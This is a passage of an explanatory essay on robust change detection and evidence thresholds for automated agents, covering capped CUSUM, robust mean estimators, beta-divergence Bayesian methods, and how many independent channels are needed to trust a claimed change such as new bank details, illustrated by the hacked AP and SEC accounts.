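The average run length is the better target for an agent that runs for years, because the agent will meet many real changes, it can restart the detector after each alarm, and its detection delay should not get worse with age. The stricter standard suits an alarm that triggers an irreversible action, such as dropping a supplier for good. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate criterion from the statistician Tze Leung Lai, which limits the chance of a false alarm in any window of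 m observations. An auditor can check this limit more easily than an average. To keep the chance below 1 percent in any window of 1,000 quotes (25 days), a version of CUSUM that uses only the last 1,000 quotes needs a threshold of ln(2 × 1,000/0.01), or 12.2, and the delay rises from 18 quotes to about 24.

Whichever measure the designer picks should cover the whole agent. A company that tracks 500 products, each with a false alarm every 250 days, averages two false alarms a day.

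### One quote of $150

If a single seller posts a quote of $150, then x = 10. That quote adds 9.5 to the CUSUM total, which triggers the alarm immediately, even if the total was zero before.

A single quote of $150 can make CUSUM signal a price rise to $105, even though the chance of a quote that high would be less than one in a billion billion if the average really were $105. This happens because CUSUM compares only the two averages it was given, and a $150 quote is about 13,000 times more probable with an average of $105 than with an average of $100. Anyone who can post one quote can therefore set off the alarm on a day of their choosing, and a clerk who mistypes a price can set it off by accident. The Bayesian method is just as sensitive to an extreme quote if it assumes normal data. The detector for late orders is safer because no order can be more than 100 percent late, so a single order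 multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1.7. Robust detectors put a similar cap on the effect of each value when the data have no natural limit.

The other difficulty, which a cap doesn't solve, is that an alarm shows that the data no longer fit the old model but not why. Tartakovsky and colleagues also review procedures that identify the kind of change by comparing the data with a list of possible new distributions. A designer could put "prices rose" and "someone is planting quotes" on that list. The procedure would tell them apart if the planted quotes had a pattern of their own, but not if an adversary controlled enough accounts to imitate a price rise exactly.

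## Keeping planted observations from raising or hiding the alarm

Plain CUSUM lets an adversary who can write to the stream fake a change, hide one or distort its date. In the 0-to-1 example with a threshold of 9.2, a single quote of $150 is enough to trigger a false alarm. One very low quote returns the total to zero and erases the evidence for a real rise. CUSUM dates a change from the last time the total was zero, so a very low quote planted 15 quotes after a real rise makes the rise look at least 15 quotes more recent than it was.

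### Capping each step

The simplest defense limits how much one observation can add to the total. Suppose the agent adds x − 0.5 as before, but never more than 1, so a quote of $107.50 counts as much as one of $150. The capped total can't exceed the uncapped one, so on honest data the alarm never comes earlier than before, and the average run length is still at least 10,000. If the total starts at zero, an adversary now needs ten planted quotes in a row to raise the alarm, instead of one.

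The cap also discards some honest evidence. After a real rise, it lowers the average step from 0.5 to about 0.3, which lengthens the delay from about 18 quotes to about 30.

In return, the agent gets a guarantee that holds even while somebody is planting quotes. In the betting argument for CUSUM, each step multiplies the gambler's money by e^step, and false alarms are rare as long as this factor averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. With the cap, the factor averages 0.873 on honest quotes, and a planted quote can make it at most e, or 2.72. If 5 percent of quotes are planted, the average is at most

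0.95 × 0.873 + 0.05 × 2.72 = 0.965.

That is below 1, so the average run length is still at least 10,000, whatever the adversary plants. A different cap gives a different bargain:

| Largest upward step | Planted quotes needed in a row | Delay after a real rise | Planted share the guarantee tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 22 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 6.9% |
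| 0.5 | 19 | 91 | 27% |

The last column assumes that each quote has at most the stated chance of being false, given all the quotes before it. Two hostile accounts could break this assumption by posting late one day and early the next, which puts four false quotes in a row. Shuffling each day's quotes before adding them up nearly restores it.

An upward cap doesn't protect against very low quotes, and it makes a change easier to hide. If two of 40 accounts are hostile, about one quote in 20 is false. After a real rise, 19 honest quotes raise the capped total by only 5.7 on average before the next false quote resets it to zero. Without the cap, they would raise it by 9.5, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

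The agent can limit downward steps too, so that every step lies between −1 and 1. Honest low quotes then also lower the total less, so the new total can exceed the old one and the designer has to set the threshold again. With 5 percent planted quotes, the average factor is 1.01, slightly too high. Shrinking every step by 4 percent brings it below 1, which has the same effect as raising the threshold from 9.2 to 9.6. The delay is then about 29 quotes, and an adversary who plants low quotes at every opportunity can extend it only to about 36. To cancel the rise completely, the adversary would need about 25 percent of the quotes. No detector that relies on data alone could work beyond about 28 percent. Peter Huber proved in 1965 that a likelihood ratio with suitable caps at both ends gives the best worst-case test between two contaminated distributions, which helps explain why such a simple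 rule comes close to this limit.

### Averages that resist planted values

CUSUM requires the averages before and after the change. An agent that knows neither can compare the average of a recent window with that of an earlier one. Ordinary averages don't protect against planted observations, because one value 100 standard deviations from the mean moves the average of 100 observations by one standard deviation.

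The median is much harder to move. If honest data are normal and 10 percent of a large window is false, the median shifts by at most 0.14 standard deviations. An adversary who pushes one window down and the other up can fake a change of 0.28, so the alarm threshold has to be a little higher. The adversary can also make a real change look 0.28 smaller, so only real changes above about 0.56 are certain to raise the alarm.

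Even on honest data, a median needs about 57 percent more observations than an average for the same precision if the data are normally distributed. It can also fail to show a real change that affects a minority of cases. If 5 percent of a supplier's deliveries start to arrive 20 days late, the median delay stays at zero.

A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values, say 10 percent at each end, and averages the rest. It makes better use of honest data than the median. Planted values just inside the cut still count toward the average, but they can't be extreme. This protection fails if the adversary controls more of the window than the agent trims at one end.

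The *robust univariate mean estimator* (RUME) chooses its cut from the data:

1. Split the window at random into two halves.
2. In one half, find the shortest interval that contains a share of about 1 − 2ε of the points, or somewhat less if the window is small.
3. Average those points of the other half that fall inside this interval.

If honest data have a standard deviation of σ, at most a share ε of them can lie more than σ/√ε from their mean (Chebyshev's inequality). An interval of length 2σ/√ε around the mean therefore holds about 1 − 2ε of all points, and the shortest interval holding that share can't be longer. Both intervals contain more than half of the points, so they overlap, and any planted value that survives in the shortest interval is within 4σ/√ε of the true mean. A share ε of such values moves the average by at most about 4σ√ε. No method can improve on this by more than a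 constant factor, because the lower bound on the error for data with a known variance is also of the order σ√ε.

### Scanning a stored record

Li and Yu build their detector, ARC, from this estimator. ARC slides a pair of adjacent windows along a stored record and computes RUME for each window. It declares a change wherever the difference between the two estimates is larger than at any nearby position and exceeds a threshold. If the jumps are large enough for the given ε and each window is shorter than a quarter of the shortest regime, ARC very probably finds the right number of changes and dates each to within one window length. It needs data from both sides of a change, so it is better suited to auditing a log than to raising a live alarm.

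Li and Yu tested ARC on daily readings of fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing from April 2017 to February 2021. On the original data, ARC and two earlier robust methods each found two changes. Li and Yu then set 100 of the first 1,000 readings to a single high value and 50 of the remaining readings to a single low value, which created a false drop in January 2020. Both earlier methods missed the two original changes and reported the false one. One of them, by Paul Fearnhead and Guillem Rigaill, uses a "biweight" loss, which stops counting extra distance once a value is far from the local average. That works against isolated outliers, but here the planted values all supported the same false drop.

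ARC's result depends on its random splits, so Li and Yu ran it 1,000 times on the altered data, using a version that chooses ε automatically. It found the two original changes in 753 runs and only one of them in 86. In 126 runs it reported the false change as well. Nobody knows whether the two original changes were real, so the test measures how much an attack can alter a detector's output, not whether that output is correct.

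Results were more mixed in simulations, where the truth is known. Li and Yu simulated 5,000 observations with no real change and planted values of −3 in the first half and 3 in the second. At a contamination rate of 10 percent, a robust version of CUSUM reported a false change in all 100 runs, while ARC correctly reported none in 83. At 5 percent, the robust CUSUM correctly reported no change in 97 runs and ARC in 85. The automatic version of ARC reported changes in 23 of 100 runs on clean data.

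Li and Yu's tests of the biweight method show that a robust detector can fail abruptly. They used 10 percent false data to hide three changes. When the jumps were 0.66 standard deviations, a strict version of the method found the right number of changes in every run, while ARC did so in 77. When the jumps were 0.6, the biweight method found no changes in any run, while ARC found the right number in 32. The likely reason is the method's cutoff at 3 standard deviations. To cancel a jump of 0.66 in the average, the planted values had to be 3.3 standard deviations out, beyond the cutoff. For a jump of 0.6, they were exactly at the cutoff, and an adversary who knows the cutoff can deliberately place false data there.

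Bhatt, Fang and Li (2022), in *Offline Change Detection under Contamination*, object to ARC's random split because it can hide a change, depending on which points land in which half. Their method uses every observation but passes each one through a function that levels off, which limits how much any single value can contribute. They report faster and better detection than ARC. But they exclude an adversary who studies the data to hide a change, which is one of the attacks ARC was built to resist.

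### How long a robust live alarm takes

For live data, Tang and colleagues derive how the shortest possible detection delay depends on the size of the jump. Their detector compares the earliest observations with the latest, using medians for short windows and RUME for longer ones. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α, which is the stricter of the standards described earlier. The guarantee holds for contamination rates below 9 percent.

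In the table below, κ is the size of the jump relative to the honest noise, and Δ is the number of observations before the change. Thin tails fall off exponentially, with θ = 2 for normal data and θ = 1 for the more spread-out Laplace distribution. Heavy tails fall off only as a power of the distance, and they fall faster when v is larger. All entries omit constants.

| Regime | Jump κ, thin tails | Delay, thin tails | Jump κ, heavy tails | Delay, heavy tails |
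|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below ε log(1/ε)^(1/θ) or 1/√Δ | No guarantee possible | Below ε^(1−1/v) or 1/√Δ | No guarantee possible |
| 2 | Up to 1 | log(Δ/α)/κ² | Up to 1 | log(Δ/α)/κ² |
| 3 | From 1 to log(1/ε)^(1/θ) | log(Δ/α)/κ^θ | From 1 to ε^(−1/v) | log(Δ/α)/(v log κ) |
| 4 | Larger | log(Δ/α)/log(1/ε) | Larger | log(Δ/α)/log(1/ε) |

In regime 1, either the adversary can mask the change completely or the change came before the agent had seen enough of the old data. A user who cares about changes this small needs evidence from outside the stream.

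In Regime 2, the detection delay has the same form as it does without an adversary. Users who can tolerate that delay need only a robust detector.

A larger jump shortens the delay less in regime 3, because an extreme observation may just be ordinary noise. Doubling the jump halves the delay with Laplace noise, but with heavy tails the jump has to grow from 10 to 100 times the noise to halve it.

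By regime 4, the size of the jump no longer matters, and the agent has to see more new quotes in a row than an adversary would plausibly get to plant. At ε = 0.05, with 10,000 observations before the change and α = 1 percent, the formula gives 4.6, or about five quotes. The chance of five planted quotes in a row is one in 3.2 million at any given point, but a run of four would be too likely to occur somewhere among the 10,000 observations. The only way to speed up the alarm is to lower ε, and cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent halves the wait.

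All four regimes appeared in simulations with ε = 0.1, slightly above the range of the guarantee. But the false data in those simulations were random values with high variance, and Tang and colleagues tuned the detector's constants on streams corrupted in the same way. A designer who copies that procedure gets a detector calibrated for accidental corruption. The protection against a planned attack comes from the proof, which requires larger, more cautious thresholds.

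### The Bayesian route

The run-length method of Adams and MacKay is as sensitive to extreme values as CUSUM. Assuming heavier tails hardly helps, because it makes an outlier more probable under both the old regime and a new one, and the method depends on the ratio of those two probabilities.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, replace Bayes' rule with an updating rule based on the β-divergence. Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis by the logarithm of the probability density f it gave to each observation, and this score falls without limit as f approaches zero. The new rule uses f^β/β in place of the logarithm, along with a correction term that does not depend on the observation, so the score can't fall below a fixed level. In effect, each observation gets a weight of f^β.

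For normally distributed data with a known spread and β = 0.05, an observation's influence on the estimated average increases with its distance from that average up to 4.5 standard deviations, then declines. A value 10 standard deviations away has less influence than a value one standard deviation away. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes Bayes' rule.

Knoblauch and colleagues apply the same idea to the probabilities of the run lengths. They prove that, for a standard regression model and suitable settings, no single observation, however extreme, can make a change more likely than no change. On measurements from a drilled well, whose outliers most earlier studies had removed by hand, over 90 percent of the changes the standard method reported were false when it counted a change each time the most probable run length dropped to zero. Even with a more careful reading of its output, the standard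 method labeled eight outliers as changes, while the robust version labeled none.

The earlier robust method was slow because it had to approximate a new probability distribution for each of many run lengths at every step. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) introduced another robust rule that ran about ten times faster because its exact update takes only a few lines of algebra. In ten simulated streams with 2 percent outliers, 91 percent of the changes it reported were real, compared with 60 percent for the standard method. Its average detection delay was 1.6 observations instead of 1.1, a small difference given how much the delays varied. One of its settings came from the complete data set, which a live agent wouldn't have.

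One of their tests involves a false report of explosions at the White House, which someone planted in 2013 by hacking the Associated Press's Twitter account. The Dow Jones index fell by 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard method declared a change, but the robust one didn't. Both methods detected the crash in cryptocurrency prices when the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

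The robust method could not detect that the tweet was false. It ignored the fall because prices recovered, and it would have ignored an equally brief fall after a true report. If the hackers had held prices down for the rest of the day, the method would have accepted the run of low prices as evidence of a new regime. The theorem about single observations does not cover a long run of planted values that agree with each other. So although these methods can distinguish isolated outliers from lasting shifts, they can't determine whether a lasting shift is real or the result of a sustained campaign.

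### Planted instances and planted concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk make a similar distinction for streams of labeled examples. Planted instances are corrupted examples, perhaps with swapped labels, that need not form a consistent pattern. A planted concept is a coherent false pattern that imitates a regime change or works against a real one. Caps and robust averages are designed mainly for scattered instances, whereas the examples in a planted concept reinforce one another, as in the campaign against the price index.

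They propose a trainable detector built on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that models the statistical structure of its inputs. They modify its training to reduce the effect of corrupted examples. The detector checks how well new data fit the structure it has learned. In their experiments, it lost less performance under both kinds of attack than standard drift detectors did.

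That result doesn't contradict the limit on what can be learned from data alone, because the experimenters generated the attacks separately from the real changes and didn't require the two to match. The detector makes attacks harder, and how much harder depends on how much the adversary knows about the next regime. To measure this, an auditor should include attacks that copy real changes.

A detector may also miss a change because it measures the wrong feature of the data. All the robust averages above would not detect a doubling of the spread if the mean stayed the same. A detector that compares the latest 100 observations with the 100 before them will miss a new pattern that repeats every 100 observations, since both windows contain the same mix.

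*CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious case with two variables. In the old regime, each variable depends on its own previous value. In the new one, each depends on the other's previous value, with a positive coefficient in one case and a negative one in the other. In both regimes, the variances are the same and the two variables are uncorrelated at any given moment. A detector that monitors only those quantities misses the change, although any forecast based on the old regime is now wrong. The paper's method tracks how each observation leads to the next. An adversary who knows which features an agent monitors can confine its influence to the others, so the designer should list the features that the agent's decisions depend on and monitor those.

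### When the guess for ε is wrong

Most of these methods need a value for ε, which can't be estimated from the data if the adversary may plant anything. For example, a capped CUSUM with steps between −1 and 1 and a threshold of 9.6 is designed for 5 percent false quotes. If the true share is 20 percent, an adversary can cause a false alarm about every 300 quotes, or roughly once a week, when the designer expected at least 250 days between false alarms. Designing for 20 percent with the same caps raises the threshold to 46. The delay in detecting a real rise then grows from 29 quotes to about 140, even if nobody is planting anything.

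A wrong guess about ε can also affect whether a change seems to exist. Li and Yu ran ARC on PM2.5 readings from London, which contain many extreme values. These may be genuine readings from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which case ε is small, or corrupted readings in data that would otherwise have few extremes, in which case ε is large. With ε set to 0.01, ARC most often found four changes, while the automatic version usually found three.

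The automatic version chooses ε by a tournament. It takes a stretch of the record, computes RUME for 201 values of ε between 0 and 0.25, and compares the resulting averages in pairs to see which better fits the counts of high and low observations. It then uses the ε whose average lost the fewest comparisons. This assumes that honest data are normal and that the contamination doesn't change during the stretch. In the Beijing test, the stretch contained many planted values, so the procedure could detect them. An adversary could wait until the agent had chosen a small ε and then attack.

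Tang and colleagues suggest running the estimators for a range of values of ε and keeping only the averages that fit within all the resulting error margins. They consider this better suited to estimating an average than to deciding whether it has changed, and leave the extension to future work.

For each alarm, a designer can also work out how large ε would have to be for the alarm to be false. Suppose the medians of two large windows of quotes differ by one standard deviation. An adversary would need about 28 percent of the quotes in each window to fake this by pushing the medians in opposite directions. In the marketplace example, that means 12 of the 40 seller accounts. The company may not know the true ε, but it can find out how the marketplace verifies its sellers and judge whether one party could control 12 accounts.

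## How much evidence is enough

Whether one party controls 12 seller accounts is a matter of probability, so the company needs a rule for acting while it is still unsure. A message that announces a change can have three explanations:

- *No change*: nothing has happened, and an honest source made a mistake.
- *Real change*: the message is true.
- *Attack*: nothing has happened, but an adversary controls the source and wants the agent to believe otherwise.

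A *channel* here is any route for information that an adversary would take over as a whole, such as a mailbox or a social media account. Its *compromise probability*, q, is the chance that an adversary controls everything arriving through it.

Suppose an agent pays a company's electricity bills. In a given month, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the electricity supplier changes its bank, in which case all its emails give the new account. There is a 1 in 100 chance that a thief controls the supplier's mailbox, in which case the emails always give false account details. If neither has happened, each email has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a new account by mistake. With three hypotheses, much as with two, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

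| Emails giving a new account | No change | Real change | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 4.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 9.0% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 9.1% | 90.9% |

By the third email, a mistake is almost ruled out. But an attack is still ten times as probable as a real change, as it was at the start, because both would produce the same emails.

### A bar set by costs

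Let C be the cost of accepting a false update, compared with refusing it, and let M be the cost of refusing a true one, compared with accepting it. If the change is real with probability p, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and refusing has an expected cost of pM. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)C < pM, which rearranges to

p > C/(C + M).

In terms of odds, the agent should accept when the odds of a real change are better than C to M.

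If the agent accepts false bank details, the company loses a $50,000 payment. If it refuses true ones, the company pays $1,000 in late fees and staff time. The first mistake costs 50 times as much as the second, so the agent should accept the details only if the probability that they are true is above 50/51, or about 98 percent. At 9 percent, it should clearly refuse.

Elkan (2001) derives this threshold for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. He also warns that people often measure the two costs from different starting points, which makes the threshold meaningless. Both should be measured against the company's position before the decision.

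### What a single channel can establish

The ceiling of 9 percent in the table comes from a general limit. The likelihood ratio of everything that a channel delivers is

P(messages, if the change is real) / P(messages, if it is not).

The numerator is at most 1. The denominator is at least q, because an adversary controls the channel with probability q and, when in control, always announces the change. The ratio is therefore at most 1/q, no matter how many messages arrive or how detailed they are.

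At q = 0.01, one channel can multiply the odds by at most 100, which would raise prior odds of 1 to 999 to about 1 to 10, or 9 percent. If a second channel with the same q confirms the change, and the two fail independently, the odds rise to 10 to 1, or 91 percent. A third such channel raises them to 1,000 to 1, or 99.9 percent.

Two channels are not enough to bring the electricity payment to the 98 percent bar. Refusing has an expected cost of about $910, and accepting has an expected cost of about $4,500. Suppose the third channel is a phone call to a number already on file. The agent would pay a thief only if the details are false (9.1 percent) and the thief also controls the phone line (1 percent), for an expected cost of about $45. The call is worth making if it costs no more than about $860.

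A channel therefore cannot, on its own, establish that a change happened if such changes are much rarer than compromises of the channel. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, found the same limit in forensic testing. A laboratory can report a false match because two people happen to share a DNA profile or because it made an error. If one person in a billion has the profile but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1 percent of cases, the likelihood ratio is about 100, not a billion.

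Suppose the police found the suspect by searching a large database, so the prior odds were only 1 to 1,000. After the match, the odds are 1 to 10. If the laboratory never made errors, they would be 1,000,000 to 1. Thompson and colleagues compare these odds with two traditional legal maxims, which imply that a conviction needs odds of at least 10 to 1 or 99 to 1. They note that courts demanded precise figures for the chance of a coincidental match, while juries rarely heard an error rate. A designer makes the same mistake by quoting the strength of a channel's encryption and leaving out the chance that somebody steals the password.

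The cap assumes that an adversary who controls the channel would certainly make this particular claim. In *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, Palonen (2016) credits the philosopher John Earman with a correction. A witness who says that John Doe won the lottery may be wrong 10 percent of the time, but a mistaken witness could have named anybody, so the chance of naming John Doe by mistake is far smaller. Similarly, if an adversary would choose the claim with probability r, the cap is 1/(qr). A thief who controls a supplier's mailbox has little reason to announce new opening hours, so one email may be enough evidence for those, but r is close to 1 for new bank details.

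### The Associated Press account

At 1:07 pm Eastern time on April 23, 2013, the hacked Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the world's most trusted news sources, posted a false tweet about explosions at the White House. The account had nearly two million followers, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013). AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

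If such an attack on the White House happens once a century, and somebody hijacks the account and posts a false report of one once a decade, then on any given day a hijacking is ten times as likely as a real attack. The odds that the tweet is true are therefore 1 to 10. Both rates are guesses, and the rate for real attacks is probably too high. The 4,000 retweets don't change the odds, because they all repeat one post.

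Other evidence was available within minutes. DW notes that the story never appeared on the AP's own news wire. If the explosions had been real, the wire would almost certainly have reported them. Suppose there was a 1 in 20 chance that it would still not have reported them after five minutes. The missing report then lowers the odds to 1 to 200. An agent that only counts messages in favor of a claim can't use this kind of evidence, so a designer should record where a real change would have to show up and how soon.

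### Channels that fail together

Multiplying the odds for each new channel is right only if the channels fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that one adversary compromises all of them. Then the denominator of the likelihood ratio can't fall below 1/1,000, so the ratio can't exceed 1,000.

| Channels that agree | Independent failures only | With a 1 in 1,000 chance of joint failure |
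|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 50.0% |

The second channel still helps a good deal, but the third hardly helps, and the rest are useless. The chance of joint failure has to be below about 1 in 50,000 to meet the 98 percent threshold for the electricity payment.

Joint failures can be hard to foresee. In 2018, US prosecutors charged two alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, the group that had claimed responsibility for the AP tweet. According to the Justice Department's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy* (2018), the group's targets included the AP, Reuters, CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. If the allegation is true, the same group targeted news organizations that would normally confirm one another's reports.

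Repeating a test doesn't help if the fault comes from an earlier step. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a DNA sample contaminated before the laboratory splits it for a second test. They also describe Timothy Durham, whom an Oklahoma jury convicted of rape in 1993 based on a DNA test, a child's identification and a hair comparison, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had mistaken a mixture of two people's DNA for one person's profile. A second laboratory that interpreted the same mixture the same way would have repeated the error.

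Philosophers have debated how much evidence is enough to believe in a miracle. David Hume held that a single report of a miracle is always more likely to be false than true. A common reply is that enough independent witnesses would overcome any doubt. Ahmed (2015) argues in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the kind of independence this reply requires.

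An agent can still come to believe that a very rare event has happened. US forces seldom capture a foreign president, but when they captured Nicolás Maduro, the US government and news organizations in many countries reported it. To fake those reports, an adversary would have had to take over all of these sources at once, which is much less likely than the capture itself.

### Evidence that is too good to be true

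Additional evidence can reduce confidence, whereas in the cases so far it was at worst useless. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show this with a police line-up in *Too good to be true*. They start from even odds that the suspect is guilty. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13.3 percent of the time. The first figure comes from earlier experiments, which found that 48 percent of witnesses miss the culprit. They also assume that 1 percent of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not.

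The probability of guilt peaks at about 94 percent when three witnesses all pick the suspect, and falls to 52 percent when thirteen do. Honest witnesses often fail to recognize a guilty person, so all thirteen would pick a guilty suspect from a fair line-up only about once in 5,000 times. In a biased line-up, all thirteen pick the suspect about a quarter of the time. Unanimity among thirteen witnesses is therefore a sign that the line-up was biased, in which case their choices provide no evidence about guilt.

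Making bias rarer delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. Gunn and colleagues conclude that a decision rule may need an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. They cite as a precedent ancient Jewish law, which they read as requiring a court to acquit if it voted unanimously to convict.

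In his blog post *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he didn't believe the result for line-ups. He suspected that it depended heavily on an assumption of independence, and he noted that the paper contains no data from actual police line-ups. He found the mathematics interesting but objected to applying it to particular real situations without evidence. One reader pointed out that a striking feature, such as blond hair, can make witnesses agree even if the police did nothing wrong.

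Gelman's objection changes the numbers. Suppose that in one guilty case out of ten, all the witnesses had such a clear view that they were certain to recognize the culprit. Unanimous identifications of guilty suspects are then much more common, and with thirteen witnesses the probability of guilt is about 98 percent instead of 52. A designer therefore shouldn't build the peak at three witnesses into an agent. The 1/q cap still holds despite Gelman's objection, because it doesn't depend on independence within a channel.

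Confidence also depends on how a bad channel behaves. Gunn and colleagues note that if a biased test still carries some information, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again toward certainty. If an adversary sends the same message whatever the truth, confidence never recovers.

Their example from cryptography is closer to the simple cap. Many security systems need large prime numbers, and they check each candidate with a randomized test that wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After k rounds, the chance of a wrong pass should be at most 4^−k, so 64 rounds should bring it to 2^−128. But a memory error can flip a single bit of the program and make it accept everything. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at 2.6 × 10^−13 for a program that has been in memory for a month, which is over 2^80 times the intended risk. After about 21 rounds, further testing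 barely reduces the overall risk. Memory that detects and corrects its own errors removes most of it, so lowering q helps more here than running more tests.

### Where the probabilities come from

The designer has to supply a prior probability for the change and a value of q for each channel, all over the same period. Past records are the natural starting point for the prior, as they are for the hazard rate of a change detector. If something has not happened in n cases, a standard estimate of the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). For a supplier that has kept the same bank for 60 months, this puts the chance of a change in the next month at 1 in 62, or 1.6 percent. The estimate is that high mostly because 60 months is a short record, and records from hundreds of similar suppliers would give a better figure.

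We can also estimate q from a channel's record, but a good record can be misleading. Palonen considers an agent that has received n reports of an ordinary event and then one report of an event it has never encountered. If n is large, both the new event and false reports of it must be very rare, or the agent would probably have received such a report earlier. These two effects cancel, and the probability that the report is true approaches 50 percent. If three earlier reports of the rare event turned out to be false, the probability is still about 20 percent.

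This reasoning assumes that a source is as likely to be wrong about a rare event as about a common one. Palonen suspects that treating reports of rare events as less reliable is bias unless there are clear grounds for it. An adversary provides such grounds, because a thief who controls a mailbox may leave a thousand ordinary messages alone and falsify only the one that changes a bank account. The thousand true messages are therefore very little evidence that the bank account message is true.

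Better evidence for q comes from records of break-ins at similar organizations, and from tests that the people being tested don't know about. Thompson and colleagues report that experts regard external blind tests as the best source of laboratory error rates. They also report that most laboratories' tests were not blind and may have used easier samples than real cases. A company could likewise send its own agent false bank details without warning the staff who check them.

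An estimate of q can also go out of date without anyone noticing. In January 2024, somebody hijacked the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) account on X, formerly Twitter. The SEC explains in *SECGov X Account* (2024) that X had switched off the account's extra login protection in July 2023, at the request of SEC staff who were having trouble logging in. It stayed off until after the attack. An auditor still using an estimate of q from June 2023 would have had too low a figure for six months.

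That attack also shows why q depends on the claim. On January 9, the hijacked account falsely announced that the SEC had approved investment funds that hold bitcoin. The SEC did approve the funds the next day, a decision that Fortune's *The SEC's X account got hacked by a 25-year-old* (2024) calls long-awaited. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* (2025).

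The attackers wanted to move the price of bitcoin, and a false approval was most believable when traders expected a real one. A real approval and an attack therefore became more likely at the same time. An agent that accepted weaker evidence because it expected approval would have been easiest to fool just when an attack was most likely. It could have checked the SEC's website, where the SEC says it publishes all its decisions before repeating them on social media.

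An adversary who acts for money attacks when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The man who took over the phone number linked to the SEC's account admitted to receiving about $50,000 for such work. At that price, an electricity payment of $1 million is worth stealing but one of $50,000 isn't, so the same mailbox should have a higher q for the larger payment. A company that gives its agent authority over more money should estimate q again, because a clean record from when the agent controlled little money is weak evidence about whether it will be attacked now.

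The agent's own rule for accepting a change also affects q. If one channel is enough to change a bank account, a thief needs to break into only one, but fewer thieves will try if the agent requires three, because controlling one is then worth nothing by itself. In their prime-number example, Gunn and colleagues assume that the adversary has supplied a non-prime chosen to be as hard to detect as possible, and calculate the chance that it passes, so they don't have to guess the adversary's intentions. A designer can do the same by first asking how often a determined attack on the agent would succeed, and then accounting for the probability of an attack.

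### If q is wrong by a factor of ten

Nobody is likely to know q precisely, so the next table gives the probability of a real change for three values of q, assuming a prior of 1 in 1,000 and no joint failures.

| Channels that agree | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 91% |
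| 5 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

To reach the 98 percent threshold, the agent needs two channels if q is 0.1 percent, three if it is 1 percent and five if it is 10 percent. A tenfold error in the prior changes the odds by a factor of 10, but a tenfold error in q changes them by a factor of 10 for each channel, or 1,000 with three channels.

Guessing too low is usually worse than guessing too high. If the designer assumes 1 percent and the truth is 10 percent, the agent accepts a new account after three channels confirm it, and half of the new accounts it accepts belong to thieves. If the designer assumes 10 percent and the truth is 1 percent, the agent asks for two more confirmations than it needs. But if only three channels exist, the agent can then never accept a new account.

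A designer can also run the calculation in reverse to find how large q can be before the decision changes. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and costs of 50 to 1, the limit is about 1 in 50,000 for one channel, 0.45 percent for two, 2.7 percent for three and 6.7 percent for four. It is much easier to judge whether a mailbox, a web portal and a phone line each have less than a 2.7 percent chance of being controlled by a thief than to estimate the exact chance for any of them.

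The limit on joint failure stays at 1 in 50,000 however many channels the agent consults. At one trial a month, a failure that rare would happen about once in 4,000 years, so no incident record could confirm it. The designer would have to argue from how the channels work, for instance by showing that they share no staff, passwords or software. If that argument isn't convincing, it may be easier to reduce C, the loss a false update can cause.

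### Different bars for different beliefs

An agent that applies the same threshold of evidence to everything it learns will demand too little for some beliefs and too much for others. Elkan's example of card payments shows how the required probability depends on the amount at stake. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should approve a $10 payment if it is at least 60 percent likely to be legitimate, a $100 payment at 85 percent and a $1,000 payment at 96 percent.

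The same approach gives very different requirements for a purchasing agent's beliefs. In this table, every change has a prior of 1 in 1,000, every channel has a q of 1 percent, and the channels fail independently.

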